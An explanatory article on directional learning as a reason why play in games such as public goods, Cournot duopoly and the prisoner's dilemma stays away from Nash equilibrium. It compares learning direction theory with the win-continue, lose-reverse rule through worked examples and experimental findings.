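# Directional learning as an explanation for persistent deviations from Nash equilibrium

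## Games, Nash equilibrium and lasting departures from it

Directional learning is a form of trial and error. In its simplest version, someone who raised a price, bid or donation and then earned more raises it again, and someone who earned less lowers it. A person can do this without understanding the situation or seeing anyone else in it. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on other people's choices as well as their own. Its standard prediction is Nash equilibrium, and several researchers have proposed directional learning as a reason why behaviour sometimes stays away from it. The proposal raises the mathematical question of where a population of such learners ends up and the empirical question of whether people really learn this way.

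A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that gives each player a payoff for every combination of strategies. In most experiments the payoff is money. A best reply is a strategy that earns a player the most given what the others do. A dominant strategy is a best reply whatever the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, so no player gains by changing strategy alone, though two or more players who changed together might all gain.

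A player can choose a single action or use a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions with fixed probabilities, for instance by tossing a coin. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

### Four games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

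| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns one more by defecting (4 instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects), and the same holds for B. Defecting is therefore dominant, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect and earn 1, although both would earn 3 if both cooperated.

The public goods game extends the same conflict to more players and finer choices. Each player starts with some money and chooses how much of it to contribute to a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. A player's payoff is the amount kept plus R times the total contributions. R, the marginal per-capita return, is the amount each player receives when anyone contributes one unit, and it equals the multiplier divided by the number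 of players.

In a game with four players, 10 tokens each and R = 0.4, a player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4. This loss of 0.6 does not depend on what the others do, so contributing nothing is the dominant strategy. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing, which leaves each player with 10. But each contributed token also gives 0.4 to each of the other three players, so the group as a whole gains 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 16, but a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute fully earns 22.

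This conflict exists only when R is between 1/n and 1, where n is the group size (Nax and Perc, 2015, *Directional learning and the provisioning of public goods*). When R is below 1/n, a contribution costs more than the whole group gets back, so contributing nothing is best for everyone. When R is above 1, contributing everything is the dominant strategy. Between these limits, the equilibrium is to contribute nothing, whether R is 0.3 or 0.9. With two players and an all-or-nothing choice, a public goods game in this range is a prisoner's dilemma.

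In the Cournot duopoly, named after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, two firms each choose how much to produce. Suppose that production costs nothing and that the market price is 12 minus the total quantity. If the rival makes q units, a firm's best reply is (12 − q)/2. This depends on q, so neither firm has a dominant strategy. Both firms are making their best reply only when each makes 4 units, which is the Nash equilibrium. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16. If each made only 3 units, the price would be 6 and each would earn 18, which maximizes their combined profit. This collusive outcome is better for both firms but worse for their customers. It is not an equilibrium, because either firm could raise its output to 4.5 and earn 20.25, while the other's profit would fall to 13.5.

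In matching pennies, each of two players shows heads or tails. A wins a coin from B if the two sides match and loses one to B if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, since the loser would always want to switch. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random, showing heads half the time. No outcome is better for both players than this equilibrium, because whatever one wins the other loses.

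In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, a player is willing to mix only when both actions earn the same on average, and the opponent's probabilities make them equal. Suppose a match on heads now earns A 3 coins instead of 1, with everything else unchanged, so that B still loses only 1. In equilibrium A still shows heads half the time, while B now shows heads only a third of the time. Few people would predict this, since common sense suggests that A should show heads more often, so games of this kind are a hard test for the theory.

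### Where play comes to rest

The definition of Nash equilibrium does not specify how players would reach it. They might reason their way to it, but evolutionary game theory assumes less of them. A population of players repeats the game for many rounds, each player adjusts by a simple rule, and the theorist asks where the population comes to rest. The word "evolutionary" comes from biology, where more successful types leave more offspring, but here only behaviour has to change. When the rule involves chance, no single state lasts for ever, so "rest" refers to the stationary distribution, the long-run share of time that the process spends in each state.

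A population whose players follow simple rules can still reach equilibrium, depending on the rule and the game. *Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016) describes a growing body of theory in which players who know nothing about the game or each other reach Nash equilibrium, or come near it, in many types of games.

Play that differs from equilibrium may still be moving toward it, may have settled somewhere else, or may never settle. People often confuse these cases, which can look alike over a short stretch of data.

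Slow convergence is the easiest of these possibilities to mistake for something else. If the two Cournot firms start at the collusive 3 units and each round move one hundredth of the way towards their best reply, each produces 3.14 units after ten rounds, and an observer who stopped there might well report collusion. Each firm's output reaches 3.78 units after a hundred rounds and 3.99 after three hundred. The firms were moving slowly towards equilibrium the whole time, with nothing holding them away from it.

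Many public goods experiments stop after ten rounds, which leaves doubt about whether the departures from equilibrium they record would last. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran much longer experiments with groups of ten and R = 0.30. In two groups that played 40 rounds, average contributions fell from 57.5% of the available money to 6.8%. One group of players from those sessions then played 60 rounds, and their contributions fell from 51% to 19.2%. On these figures, most of the departure that a ten-round experiment would have recorded was slow movement towards equilibrium, but the experienced players were still contributing about a fifth of their money in round 60, above the equilibrium of zero.

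In the same sessions, contributions fell more slowly when the game was going to last longer. Contributions in rounds eight to ten differed between long and short games, even though players had played the same number of rounds. Isaac and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that people look ahead and contribute early in the hope of encouraging others. The evidence for that interpretation is weak, because it comes from three long sessions with players who had taken part before. Still, the result complicates any theory of learning, since a rule that reacts only to past payoffs has no obvious way to account for the number of rounds remaining.

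The claim that play settles away from equilibrium is stronger than the claim that it converges slowly, as in the Cournot example, because more time would not bring it to equilibrium. Nax and Perc simulated directional learners in a public goods game with R = 0.7 and started all of them at zero contributions, the Nash equilibrium. The population drifted to a stable state in which some members were always contributing. The rarer the random adjustments that set off this drift, the longer the population stayed at equilibrium.

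Cycling is easiest to see in matching pennies, where A wins if the coins match and B wins if they differ. Suppose both players start with heads and then choose the best reply to the other's previous move. B switches to tails, A follows, B switches back to heads, and A follows again. After four rounds they are back where they began, and the cycle repeats forever. Each player shows heads exactly half the time, as in equilibrium, yet an onlooker could predict every move. Because average frequencies can match the equilibrium even when play does not, anyone testing a learning rule on such a game has to look at the order of the moves as well as their frequency.

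Here, persistent deviation means play that stays away from Nash equilibrium in the long run, whether it settles somewhere else or cycles. Play that converges to equilibrium does not count, even if it converges very slowly.

### The puzzle in public goods experiments

Most of the evidence for lasting departures from Nash equilibrium comes from the public goods game. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West pooled 237 published games with 17,940 participants. On average, people first contributed 49% of their money, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. At that rate, a group would need about twenty rounds to reach zero.

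Contributions also depend on R, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. The equilibrium contribution is zero whenever R lies between 1/n and 1, so changing R within that range should make no difference. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated the effect of R from that of the number of players and found that groups of 4 and of 10 both contributed more at R = 0.75 than at R = 0.30. Slow convergence would explain a gap between play and equilibrium, but not why the gap grows with R, unless R also changes how fast people learn.

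van den Berg, Dewitte and colleagues (2020), in *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions in the one-shot public goods game*, drew the relationship in much finer detail. They recruited 648 people online, put them in groups of three and gave each person one of twelve values of R, from 0.367 to 0.833, for ten rounds with new partners every time. Average contributions climbed steeply up to an R of about 0.55, then more gently, and hardly moved above 0.7, where they levelled off at around 63% of the money. The value of R also affected how well contributions held up. At the lowest R they fell from 38% to 17% over the ten rounds, and at the highest only from 68% to 61%. The gap between the two conditions thus widened from 30 percentage points to 44.

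Those two numbers matter for learning theories because learning from one's own payoffs can widen a gap but cannot produce one in the first round, when nobody has any experience to learn from. Whether a gap exists in the first round is disputed. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024) had over 700 people in groups of four each make a single decision. Doubling R from 0.4 to 0.8 had no significant effect. People contributed between 40% and 50% either way, and the sample was large enough to detect a difference of about 8 points.

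*Private costs and public benefits* (Goeree, Holt and Laury, 2002) reports a contrasting result from an experiment in which 32 students also received no feedback. The same change in R, again in groups of four, raised the average contribution from 4.9 tokens out of 25 to 10.6. The results may differ because these students filled in ten versions of the game on one sheet and could compare them, whereas each participant in the single-decision study saw only one value of R. The participants of van den Berg and colleagues could not make that comparison, but they had played two practice rounds and knew that more rounds were coming. R seems to affect contributions most reliably when people can compare a decision with something else, such as another version of the game or an earlier round. The effect is well established for repeated play, as Struwe and colleagues acknowledge despite their own null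 result.

The effect of R also depends on group size. Isaac and colleagues found no difference in contributions between R = 0.30 and R = 0.75 in groups of 40 and 100. In groups of 40, they had to cut R to 0.03 before contributions decayed as they do in small groups with a low return. They also tried an evolutionary model by John Miller and James Andreoni, in which strategies that earn more than average spread through the population. The model correctly predicts that contributions rise with both R and group size, but it also implies that groups with the same product of R and number of players behave identically. In fact, groups of 4 with R = 0.75 contributed consistently more than groups of 10 with R = 0.30.

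Researchers have proposed several explanations for the effect of R. One is that people who care about others give more when R is higher, because each token then does the rest of the group more good. Another is that people make mistakes more often when the mistakes cost them less. A token contributed by mistake loses its owner 0.70 at R = 0.30 but only 0.25 at R = 0.75. These two explanations are hard to separate in an ordinary experiment because, as Goeree and colleagues point out, raising R both lowers the cost of giving and increases the benefit to others.

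A third explanation is confusion: many people do not at first see that contributing costs them money, and they learn this more slowly when R is high because the gains from others' contributions make the loss harder to notice. Directional learning, as Nax and Perc apply it, adds a group effect. If enough players happen to start contributing in the same round, they can all see their payoffs rise, so they continue in that direction. The number needed falls as R rises, from three players at R = 0.4 to two at R = 0.75.

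## The learning rule and its two versions

Directional learning refers to two different rules. In learning direction theory, a player understands the situation well enough to see after each round whether a higher or lower choice would have given a higher payoff, and tends to move in that direction. Under win-continue, lose-reverse, a player uses only trial and error, continuing in the same direction if the last change raised the payoff and reversing if it lowered it. The two rules often lead to the same move, but they can lead to opposite moves when other players have also changed their choices.

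### Learning direction theory

The theory comes from the German economist Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with John Nash and John Harsanyi. Selten spent much of his career trying to describe how people decide when they cannot calculate the best option, or do not try to. He and Heinz Sauermann published an early result, aspiration adaptation theory, in German in 1962, and Selten (1996) presented it in English in *Aspiration Adaptation Theory*. In that theory, a decision maker has a target for each of several goals, raises targets that prove reachable and lowers those that do not. Directional learning keeps the idea of moving step by step along a scale, but the decision maker adjusts the choice itself, such as a price or a bid, rather than a target.

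Learning direction theory began with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had students play a series of ten-round games, each against a different opponent. Experienced players usually cooperated until shortly before the end, when one of them defected. Each player therefore had to choose the round in which to defect first, and these choices can be ordered from early to late. In the model, a player whose opponent defected first may plan to defect one round sooner in the next game. A player who defected in the same round as the opponent may also plan to defect one round sooner, but with a lower probability. A player who defected first may plan to defect one round later.

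A player who defected first and profited from it still has some reason to wait longer next time, and none to defect sooner. Suppose the player defects in round 8 while the opponent is still cooperating. The player cannot tell whether the opponent would have defected in round 9, in round 10 or not at all, and in the last two cases waiting until round 9 would have earned more. Selten and Stoecker contrast this with the mathematical learning models of the time, in which it was generally clear whether an experience had rewarded the player's behaviour. Their player changes behaviour because a different choice might have earned more money, even after doing well.

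The standard illustration, from Selten and Buchta's *Experimental Sealed Bid First Price Auctions with Directly Observed Bid Functions*, is an archer aiming at a tree trunk. If he misses to the right, he shifts the bow to the left, and if he misses to the left, he shifts it to the right. Selten, Abbink and Cox (2001) point out in *Learning Direction Theory and the Winner's Curse* that even this simple correction requires him to see on which side the arrow passed and to understand how moving the bow changes its flight. If he had to aim by looking in a mirror, the same miss might call for the opposite correction. The theory applies only to people who both get the right kind of feedback and understand what causes what.

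Selten and colleagues state the rule for any choice on a scale. If only a change in one direction, higher or lower, might have improved on the last choice, the player next moves in that direction or repeats the choice. They call this ex-post rationality, because the player judges the choice after the event.

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, for example, the highest bidder gets the object and pays their bid. A bidder who values the object at 100 might bid 80.

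- If the bid wins, a lower one might have won as well, so the bidder tends to bid less next time.
- If a rival wins with 90, a bid of 91 would have made a profit, so the bidder tends to bid more.
- If a rival wins with 110, no profitable bid would have won, and the rule gives no direction.

Selten and colleagues treat the rule as a tendency and accept that other influences will sometimes push a choice the other way. They predict only that when people change a choice, they change it in the indicated direction more often than chance would produce.

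Working out how often people would follow the theory by chance is harder than it looks. In an experiment by Selten and colleagues, people bid for an item and learned its value only afterwards, so each bid turned out to be too high or too low. Someone who bid at random would have moved in the direction the theory predicts about two thirds of the time, because after a high bid, the item's value was probably lower than the bid, and the next random bid would probably be lower too. A test of the same task that used 50% as its benchmark would therefore find support for the theory even in random bids. To estimate the chance rate, Selten and colleagues kept each person's sequence of bids, shuffled the item values, and counted how often the bids fitted the shuffled values.

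The theory also doesn't specify how far a player moves. In *Predicting Efficiency in Threshold Public Good Games*, Alberti, Cartwright and Cartwright (2021) compare two ways to determine this. Suppose a player contributed $20 and later sees that $30 would have been best and would have earned $50 more. Under best-reply learning, the player raises the contribution in proportion to the $10 gap. Under impulse balance theory, which Selten developed later, the increase is proportional to the missed $50. The two rules differ most when a group just misses the total needed for a project to go ahead, because a tiny gap then costs everyone a lot of money.

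### Win-continue, lose-reverse

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Through Trial & Error to Collusion*, analysed the simpler rule for firms that choose how much to produce. They called it trial and error, but win-continue, lose-reverse describes it better. Write q for a firm's quantity, π for its profit and t for the current round. The firm first works out a direction, s:

s(t) = sign[q(t) − q(t−1)] × sign[π(t) − π(t−1)]

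Here "sign" means +1 for an increase and −1 for a decrease. The firm then moves one step of size δ in that direction, without going below zero:

q(t+1) = q(t) + δ × s(t)

A firm that raised its output and earned more gets (+1) × (+1) = +1, so it raises output again. A firm that cut its output and earned less gets (−1) × (−1) = +1, so it also raises output. In the other two cases the product is −1 and the firm cuts output. If its quantity or profit stayed the same, the firm raises, cuts or keeps its output at random. Huck and colleagues also let each firm ignore the rule with a small probability ε and pick a direction at random, since people make mistakes and sometimes experiment.

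The firm does not need to know what customers will pay, what its rivals produce, how its own costs behave, or even that it has rivals. Game theorists call such a rule completely uncoupled because it depends only on a player's own past actions and payoffs. The size of the change in profit does not matter either, so a small gain leads to the same step as a large one.

Real people seldom move in equal steps, so testing for the rule in data requires a looser definition. Nax and colleagues test for "directional bias". Suppose someone contributes 10 coins, then raises the contribution. If the payoff held steady or rose, the person's next contribution should on average rise more, or fall less, than if the payoff fell. This version counts a steady payoff as a success, whereas firms in Huck and colleagues' model choose at random after one.

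It is debatable whether win-continue, lose-reverse is a version of Selten's theory. Huck and colleagues suggest that it could be. Someone who knows nothing about demand or costs still has to guess where better choices lie, and the direction that worked last time is a reasonable guess. This reasoning is fair for a person alone, adjusting a dial to find the best setting. But it omits a comparison that Selten and colleagues consider crucial, between the payoff a player received and the payoff another choice would have brought in the same round. Win-continue, lose-reverse compares payoffs from two different rounds, and other people may have changed their behaviour in between.

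### A case in which the rules disagree

In the earlier public goods game, with four players, 10 tokens each and R = 0.4, a player called Ann contributes 4 tokens in one round and the other three contribute 12 between them. Ann earns the 6 tokens she kept plus 0.4 × 16, or 12.4. In the next round she contributes 5, and the others happen to raise their total to 18. Ann now earns 5 + 0.4 × 23 = 14.2.

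She raised her contribution and her payoff went up by 1.8, so under win-continue, lose-reverse she contributes 6 next time.

Under learning direction theory, if she understands the game, she asks what she would have earned in the second round with a different contribution. If she had contributed nothing and the others had still contributed 18, she would have earned 10 + 0.4 × 18 = 17.2, which is 3 more than she got. Each token she contributed cost her 0.6, so she tends to contribute less.

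The two rules disagree because Ann's own extra token lowered her payoff by 0.6, while the others' six extra tokens raised it by 2.4. Learning direction theory isolates the effect of her own token by holding the others' contributions fixed. Win-continue, lose-reverse uses the total change in her payoff, so Ann in effect credits her own token with the gain from the others' tokens.

In general, if Ann changes her contribution by Δc and the others change their total by ΔC, her payoff changes by

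R × ΔC − (1 − R) × Δc

When Ann raises her contribution, her payoff goes up only if the others' total increase, ΔC, is more than (1 − R)/R times her own increase, Δc. At R = 0.4, the others must add more than 1.5 tokens for each one she adds. At R = 0.75, they need to add only more than a third of a token. If Ann instead cuts her contribution by one token and the others cut theirs by two, she earns less, and under win-continue, lose-reverse she goes back up. A higher R therefore makes it easier for her to conclude wrongly that raising her contribution increases her payoff or that cutting it reduces her payoff.

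If the others do not change their contributions, every increase lowers Ann's payoff and every decrease raises it, so either rule brings her down towards zero, the Nash equilibrium. The same is true when the others move in the opposite direction to her, or in the same direction but not far enough to offset the effect of her own change on her payoff. Win-continue, lose-reverse can raise contributions in this game only because several people change theirs at once.

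Under learning direction theory, people can also stay away from the best choice, but for a different reason. They respond to what would have been best in the last round, which may not be best on average. A bidder who has just overpaid tends to bid lower, and one who has just missed a bargain tends to bid higher. Bids may hover around the level where these two tendencies balance, even if that level loses money. Selten and colleagues use this to explain why people keep bidding too much for items of unknown value. It can happen even if no other player changes their behaviour, but each round's outcome must depend partly on chance.

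The rule a person can follow depends on the feedback available, which may differ between two decisions by the same person. Nagel and Vriend (1997), in *An Experimental Study of Adaptive Behavior in an Oligopolistic Market Game*, had participants run firms that sold at a fixed price. Each period, every firm chose how much to produce and how many advertisements to send, then saw only its own demand, sales and profit. A firm with unsold goods could tell that it had produced too much, and a firm that had turned customers away could tell that it had produced too little, which is the kind of feedback the archer gets. But participants knew neither how demand responded to advertising nor how much their rivals advertised, so they could only change the number of advertisements and watch what happened to profit.

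### How other learning rules differ

Ann's case also helps distinguish directional learning from other rules that people often confuse with it. Suppose the other three players contributed 8, 6 and 4 tokens in the second round, making up their total of 18. The table shows what Ann needs to follow each rule and what she does next under it.

| Rule | What Ann needs | Her next contribution |
|---|---|---|
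| Learning direction theory | An understanding of the game and feedback about the last round | Less than 5, if she changes it |
| Win-continue, lose-reverse | Her own last two contributions and payoffs | 6 |
| Classical reinforcement | Her own past contributions and payoffs | 5 becomes more likely |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Her own last contribution and last two payoffs | 5 |
| Imitation of the top earner | Everyone's contributions and payoffs | 4 |
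| Gradient learning | The slope of her own payoff | Less than 5 |
| Fictitious play | The others' past contributions and her own payoff function | 0 |

Reinforcement learning is the hardest of these to distinguish from directional learning, and the literature does not separate the two consistently. *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, an experimental paper from 2017, classes directional learning as a variant of reinforcement learning. In classical reinforcement, however, a good payoff strengthens the action that produced it, and a larger payoff strengthens it more. Ann becomes more likely to contribute 5 again because 5 earned her 14.2. In win-continue, lose-reverse, a good result strengthens the direction of her last change, so Ann goes on to 6, which she may never have tried. Learning direction theory differs even more from reinforcement, because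 Ann's next move depends on whether she could have earned more, not on the payoff itself.

Under win-stay, lose-shift, as Nax and colleagues describe it, a player keeps the current strategy while payoffs hold steady or rise and otherwise picks a new one at random, so the rule has no direction. They also describe probe-and-adjust, in which a player occasionally tries something different, keeps it if it pays more and otherwise goes back. A separate rule by the economist Peyton Young is called trial and error and is easily confused with the rule of Huck and colleagues, but it too has players stay with what works rather than move further in the same direction. When players mostly stay put, each can also see the effects of their own changes more easily. If Ann experiments while the others hold still, the change in her payoff is due to her alone. Players who follow win-continue, lose-reverse change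 their choices nearly every round, so each keeps misreading the effects of the others' moves.

An imitator copies whoever did best, and so has to see other people's choices and payoffs. In a public goods game, the imitator always copies the person who contributed least, since everyone receives the same share of the pool. In a market where firms choose quantities, larger firms are generally more profitable. Firms that copy them expand until profits disappear because, as Friedman, Huck and colleagues explain, imitators overlook that prices fall when everyone produces more.

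According to Huck and colleagues, the closest relative of win-continue, lose-reverse is gradient learning, also known as hill climbing. A gradient learner knows the slope of the payoff at the current choice, meaning how much an extra unit would add or take away if the others stayed as they were, and moves in the direction that raises the payoff. For Ann the slope is −0.6 per token. Win-continue, lose-reverse is in effect a way for a player who does not know the slope to look for it, by taking a step and seeing whether the payoff rises. This works if the other players' choices stay fixed. In Ann's case the others changed theirs at the same time, and her payoff rose by 1.8 after one step, which wrongly suggests that the slope is positive.

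In fictitious play, a player uses how often the others chose each action in the past to forecast what they will do next, then chooses the best reply. Contributing nothing is dominant here, so Ann would drop to zero whatever the others had done. Fictitious play and gradient learning both need knowledge that win-continue, lose-reverse does not. Huck and colleagues note that fictitious play and gradient learning also lead to the Nash equilibrium in the Cournot market whenever they converge, as do nearly all the other learning processes that economists had studied by then.

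### Why the choices need an order

Both versions of directional learning require choices that lie on a scale, such as prices, quantities, bids, contributions or the round in which to defect. Neither applies to a choice between three routes to work, because someone who switches from the coast road to the motorway and arrives sooner has no further step to take in that direction. Reinforcement or win-stay, lose-shift would still work for that choice.

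Some decisions involve several scales at once. In *Experimental stock market dynamics*, Selten and Neugebauer (2019) consider an investor who learns after each period how every share performed. If small companies did better than large ones, the investor might move money towards small companies. But the same results may also show that shares with a low price relative to the company's accounts did better than expensive ones, which suggests a different move. Learning direction theory does not determine which comparison the investor will make, so Selten and Neugebauer had to test several against their data. This gives the theory more room to fit than it has when there is only one scale.

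When players can only cooperate or defect, the usual way to give them a scale to move along is to let them choose a probability of cooperating. Someone who contributes with probability 0.5 can then move up to 0.6 or down to 0.4. Nax and Perc do this in their model of public goods. If a player switches from keeping the money to contributing it and then earns more, the probability of contributing rises by δ, and if the player earns less, it falls by δ. Huck and colleagues also use probabilities in the prisoner's dilemma, but they give each player the average payoff implied by the two players' probabilities, so payoffs don't depend on the luck of individual draws.

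With only two actions, directional learning is nearly the same as reinforcement learning, because moving towards contributing is the same as strengthening the act of contributing. Nax and Perc therefore accept both names for their model. The one remaining difference is how the models treat a payoff that is positive but lower than the last one. If a player earns 10, then switches to contributing and earns 9, Nax and Perc's rule makes contributing less likely because the payoff fell, whereas a classical reinforcement model that treats every positive payoff as a reward makes it more likely.

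## Two players: cooperation, collusion and cycles

When two players both use win-continue, lose-reverse, each judges a move by a payoff that the other's move has also changed. For small moves, the change in player A's payoff is approximately

own slope × A's move + cross slope × B's move

A gradient learner follows the own slope. The cross slope is the change in A's payoff per unit increase in B's choice when A's choice stays the same. In Ann's public goods game, the own slope was −(1 − R) and the cross slope was R for each token the others contributed.

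What A learns from a move therefore depends on what B was doing at the time. The table applies this to the earlier Cournot market, where the firms make a and b units and the price is 12 minus total output.

| B's move | What A's result measures, per unit of A's move | In the Cournot market |
|---|---|---|
| None | Own slope | 12 − 2a − b |
| Same as A's | Own slope plus cross slope | 12 − 3a − b |
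| Opposite to A's | Own slope minus cross slope | 12 − a − b |
| Unrelated to A's | Own slope on average, with noise around it | 12 − 2a − b on average |

If B never moves, A climbs until A's own slope is zero, which is A's best reply. If two firms of equal size always move together, they stop climbing when 12 − 4a = 0, at the collusive output of 3 units each. If B's moves are unrelated to A's, they help A about as often as they hurt, so over many rounds A's own slope determines where A goes. Two players who use the same rule can therefore end up at the Nash equilibrium or at the joint optimum, depending on whether they move together. They cannot see each other and have no reason to coordinate, but the rule tends to make them move together.

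### From Nash equilibrium to collusion

Suppose each firm changes its output by 0.5 units a round. The Nash equilibrium is 4 units each. If B stays at 4, A earns 16 at 4 units and 15.75 at either 3.5 or 4.5, so A's output stays near 4.

If both firms cut output from 4 to 3.5, each firm's profit rises from 16 to 17.5, so both cut again, to 3, and earn 18. They cut once more, to 2.5, but profit falls to 17.5, so both start raising output. At 3 they earn 18 again, so they continue to 3.5, where profit falls and they start cutting again. They then repeat the sequence 2.5, 3, 3.5, 3, earning 17.75 each on average. If both had begun by raising output to 4.5, each firm's profit would have fallen to 13.5, and they would have reversed direction and reached the same cycle.

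To see whether the firms collude here only because they started in the same direction, suppose instead that A raises output from 4 to 4.5 while B cuts to 3.5.

| Round | Output of A and B | Price | Profit of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4 | 4 | 16, 16 |
| 2 | 4.5, 3.5 | 4 | 18, 14 |
| 3 | 5, 4 | 3 | 15, 12 |
| 4 | 4.5, 3.5 | 4 | 18, 14 |
| 5 | 4, 3 | 5 | 20, 15 |
| 6 | 3.5, 2.5 | 6 | 21, 15 |
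| 7 | 3, 3 | 6 | 18, 18 |

In round 2 total output is unchanged, so the price is too. A sells more at that price and earns more, while B sells less and earns less. In round 3 A therefore raises output again, and B switches to raising it too. The price falls and both earn less, so both reverse direction. From then on they cut output together.

B's profit does not change in round 6, so B picks its next direction at random. The table shows what happens if B goes up. A is still cutting, so both firms reach 3 units and join the cycle described above. Other random choices delay this or lead to slightly uneven cycles nearby.

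### The duopoly theorem

Huck and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a wide range of markets with two firms. They assume that the price falls as total output rises, without too sharp a bend in the demand curve, that an extra unit never costs less to make than the one before, and that neither firm's costs are so much lower that it could charge its monopoly price and still keep the other out. If random errors are rare, the firms then spend almost all their time close to a collusive outcome, and they stay closer to it when their steps are smaller. This outcome maximizes joint profit if the firms have identical costs. If their costs differ, neither firm could earn more there without the other earning less, but the outcome need not maximize joint profit.

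The proof uses a map with A's output on one axis and B's on the other. Huck and colleagues draw a line for each firm, called its improvement frontier. When both firms raise output by one step, a firm gains if they are below its frontier and loses if they are above it. In the example, A's frontier is 3a + b = 12 and B's is a + 3b = 12. The frontiers cross where each firm produces 3 units.

The two frontiers divide the map into regions, and the firms settle into a pattern of movement within two rounds of entering a region. Both firms raise output when they are below both frontiers and cut it when they are above both. Between the frontiers, one firm produces more than the other, and a joint increase would hurt the larger firm but help the smaller one. The larger firm then alternates between cutting and raising output, with no net change, while the smaller one grows by a step every round, so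 their outputs become more equal. The gap also narrows when both firms are cutting. The smaller firm's profit usually falls first, because it sells fewer units at the higher price. It then starts raising output while the larger firm is still cutting, which closes the gap by two steps.

All these movements lead towards the point where the frontiers cross. In some markets the frontiers also cross in regions where a firm is losing money, and the firms could in principle circle one of those points for ever. But a single random error can move them away from it, whereas after errors near the collusive outcome they return to it. When both firms have the same constant cost per unit, as in the example, there are no other crossing points, and the firms get close to the collusive outcome even if they never make an error.

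Economists usually attribute collusion to an agreement or to the threat of a price war against anyone who undercuts. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Through Trial and Error to Collusion*, stress that their firms have no means of coordinating or punishing. The closest parallel they found is an old oligopoly model, associated with the economist John Hicks, in which each firm assumes that its rival will match any change in output one for one. Both models give the same equations for where the firms stop. But firms that use win-continue, lose-reverse come to match each other's changes without holding any beliefs about their rivals, whereas Hicks's firms have to assume matching from the start.

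### More firms and different steps

The theorem covers only two firms, so Huck and colleagues simulated markets with 2 to 10 firms to see whether the result holds for more. They used three combinations of demand and cost, very small steps, and a 1 in 500 chance that each firm would make an error in each round. Every simulation ended in collusion, and identical firms always reached the maximum joint profit.

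Errors mattered more in larger groups. When Huck and colleagues removed them and ran 10,000 simulations from random starting points, some markets became trapped in cycles far from any collusive outcome. This never happened with two firms, but it happened in 2.65% of runs with three firms, 7.34% with five and 20.16% with ten. Small random errors thus help collusion here by moving firms out of these cycles.

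If one firm's steps are twice as large as everyone else's, total output still settles at the level that maximizes joint profit, but that firm produces twice as much as each of the others. Huck and colleagues explain that it looks to its rivals like two firms that always move together. In the two-firm example, the firm with larger steps would make 4 units and earn 24, and the other would make 2 and earn 12. Firms also colluded when step size depended on the ratio of the last two profits.

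One modification did restore the Nash equilibrium. In a first version of the paper, from 1998, Huck and colleagues let each firm move by an amount equal to its change in profit divided by its change in output. They approximated this rule with equations in which the cross slope counts only in proportion to how fast the rival is moving, and found that the firms converge to the Cournot equilibrium. As the firms slow down, the rival's influence on each firm's profit disappears, so they can come to rest only where each firm's own slope is zero. Under win-continue, lose-reverse, the firms keep taking full steps, so each firm's moves continue to affect the other's profit. The collusive result therefore depends on people ignoring the size of a gain or loss when they decide how far to move, or at least on their steps not shrinking to zero.

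### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

*Stubborn Learning* (Laslier and Walliser, 2011) applies the same rule to games with two players and two actions. Each player has a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability of choosing one of the actions, and raises or lowers it by a small fixed amount. Each player receives the average payoff implied by the two numbers. A player who is at 0 or 1 and tries to go further stays there but remembers the intended direction.

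In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, where mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1, let x and y be the probabilities with which A and B cooperate. A's average payoff is then

1 − x + 3y

A's payoff falls by 1 per unit increase in A's own probability of cooperating, which is why defection is dominant, and rises by 3 per unit increase in B's. If both players raise their probabilities by the same amount, each gains 2 per unit and continues in the same direction. If both lower them by the same amount, each loses and reverses. If they move in opposite directions, the player whose probability rose loses and reverses, so both cooperate less in the next round. Both then lose, reverse, and become more cooperative together. Two players who start with equal probabilities reach full cooperation, as Laslier and Walliser (2015) also report in the published version.

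With unequal starts, the players raise their probabilities of cooperating by equal amounts until one of them reaches 1. Suppose A starts at 0.7 and B at 0.4. When A reaches 1, B is at 0.7. A cannot go higher, so when B next moves up, only B's own move affects B's payoff, and B loses. B turns back, which lowers A's payoff, so A moves down too. With both moving down, both lose, and both go up again. They cycle forever around the point where A always cooperates and B does so 70% of the time. A earns about 2.1 there and B about 3.3, which is more than B would get from mutual cooperation. This is still a persistent deviation from Nash equilibrium, since both earn more than 1, but the payoffs are unequal and depend on where the players began.

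Laslier and Walliser find a similar division in symmetric games in general. While both players can move freely, they head toward a point that maximizes the sum of their payoffs, at least locally. Once one player reaches the limit of its strategy range, the other is effectively adjusting alone and follows the individual incentives that underlie Nash equilibrium.

The players do not always benefit from this. In one of Laslier and Walliser's examples, a version of the battle of the sexes, two players need to choose different actions. If they do, one earns 1 and the other loses 1. If both choose the first action, each loses 2, and if both choose the second, each loses 3. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in both the players choose different actions. But players who start with equal probabilities raise and lower them together, so the probabilities stay equal. They settle where each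 chooses the first action 60% of the time and loses 1.2 on average. That is slightly better than the mixed equilibrium, in which each loses 1.4, but worse for the pair than either pure-strategy equilibrium.

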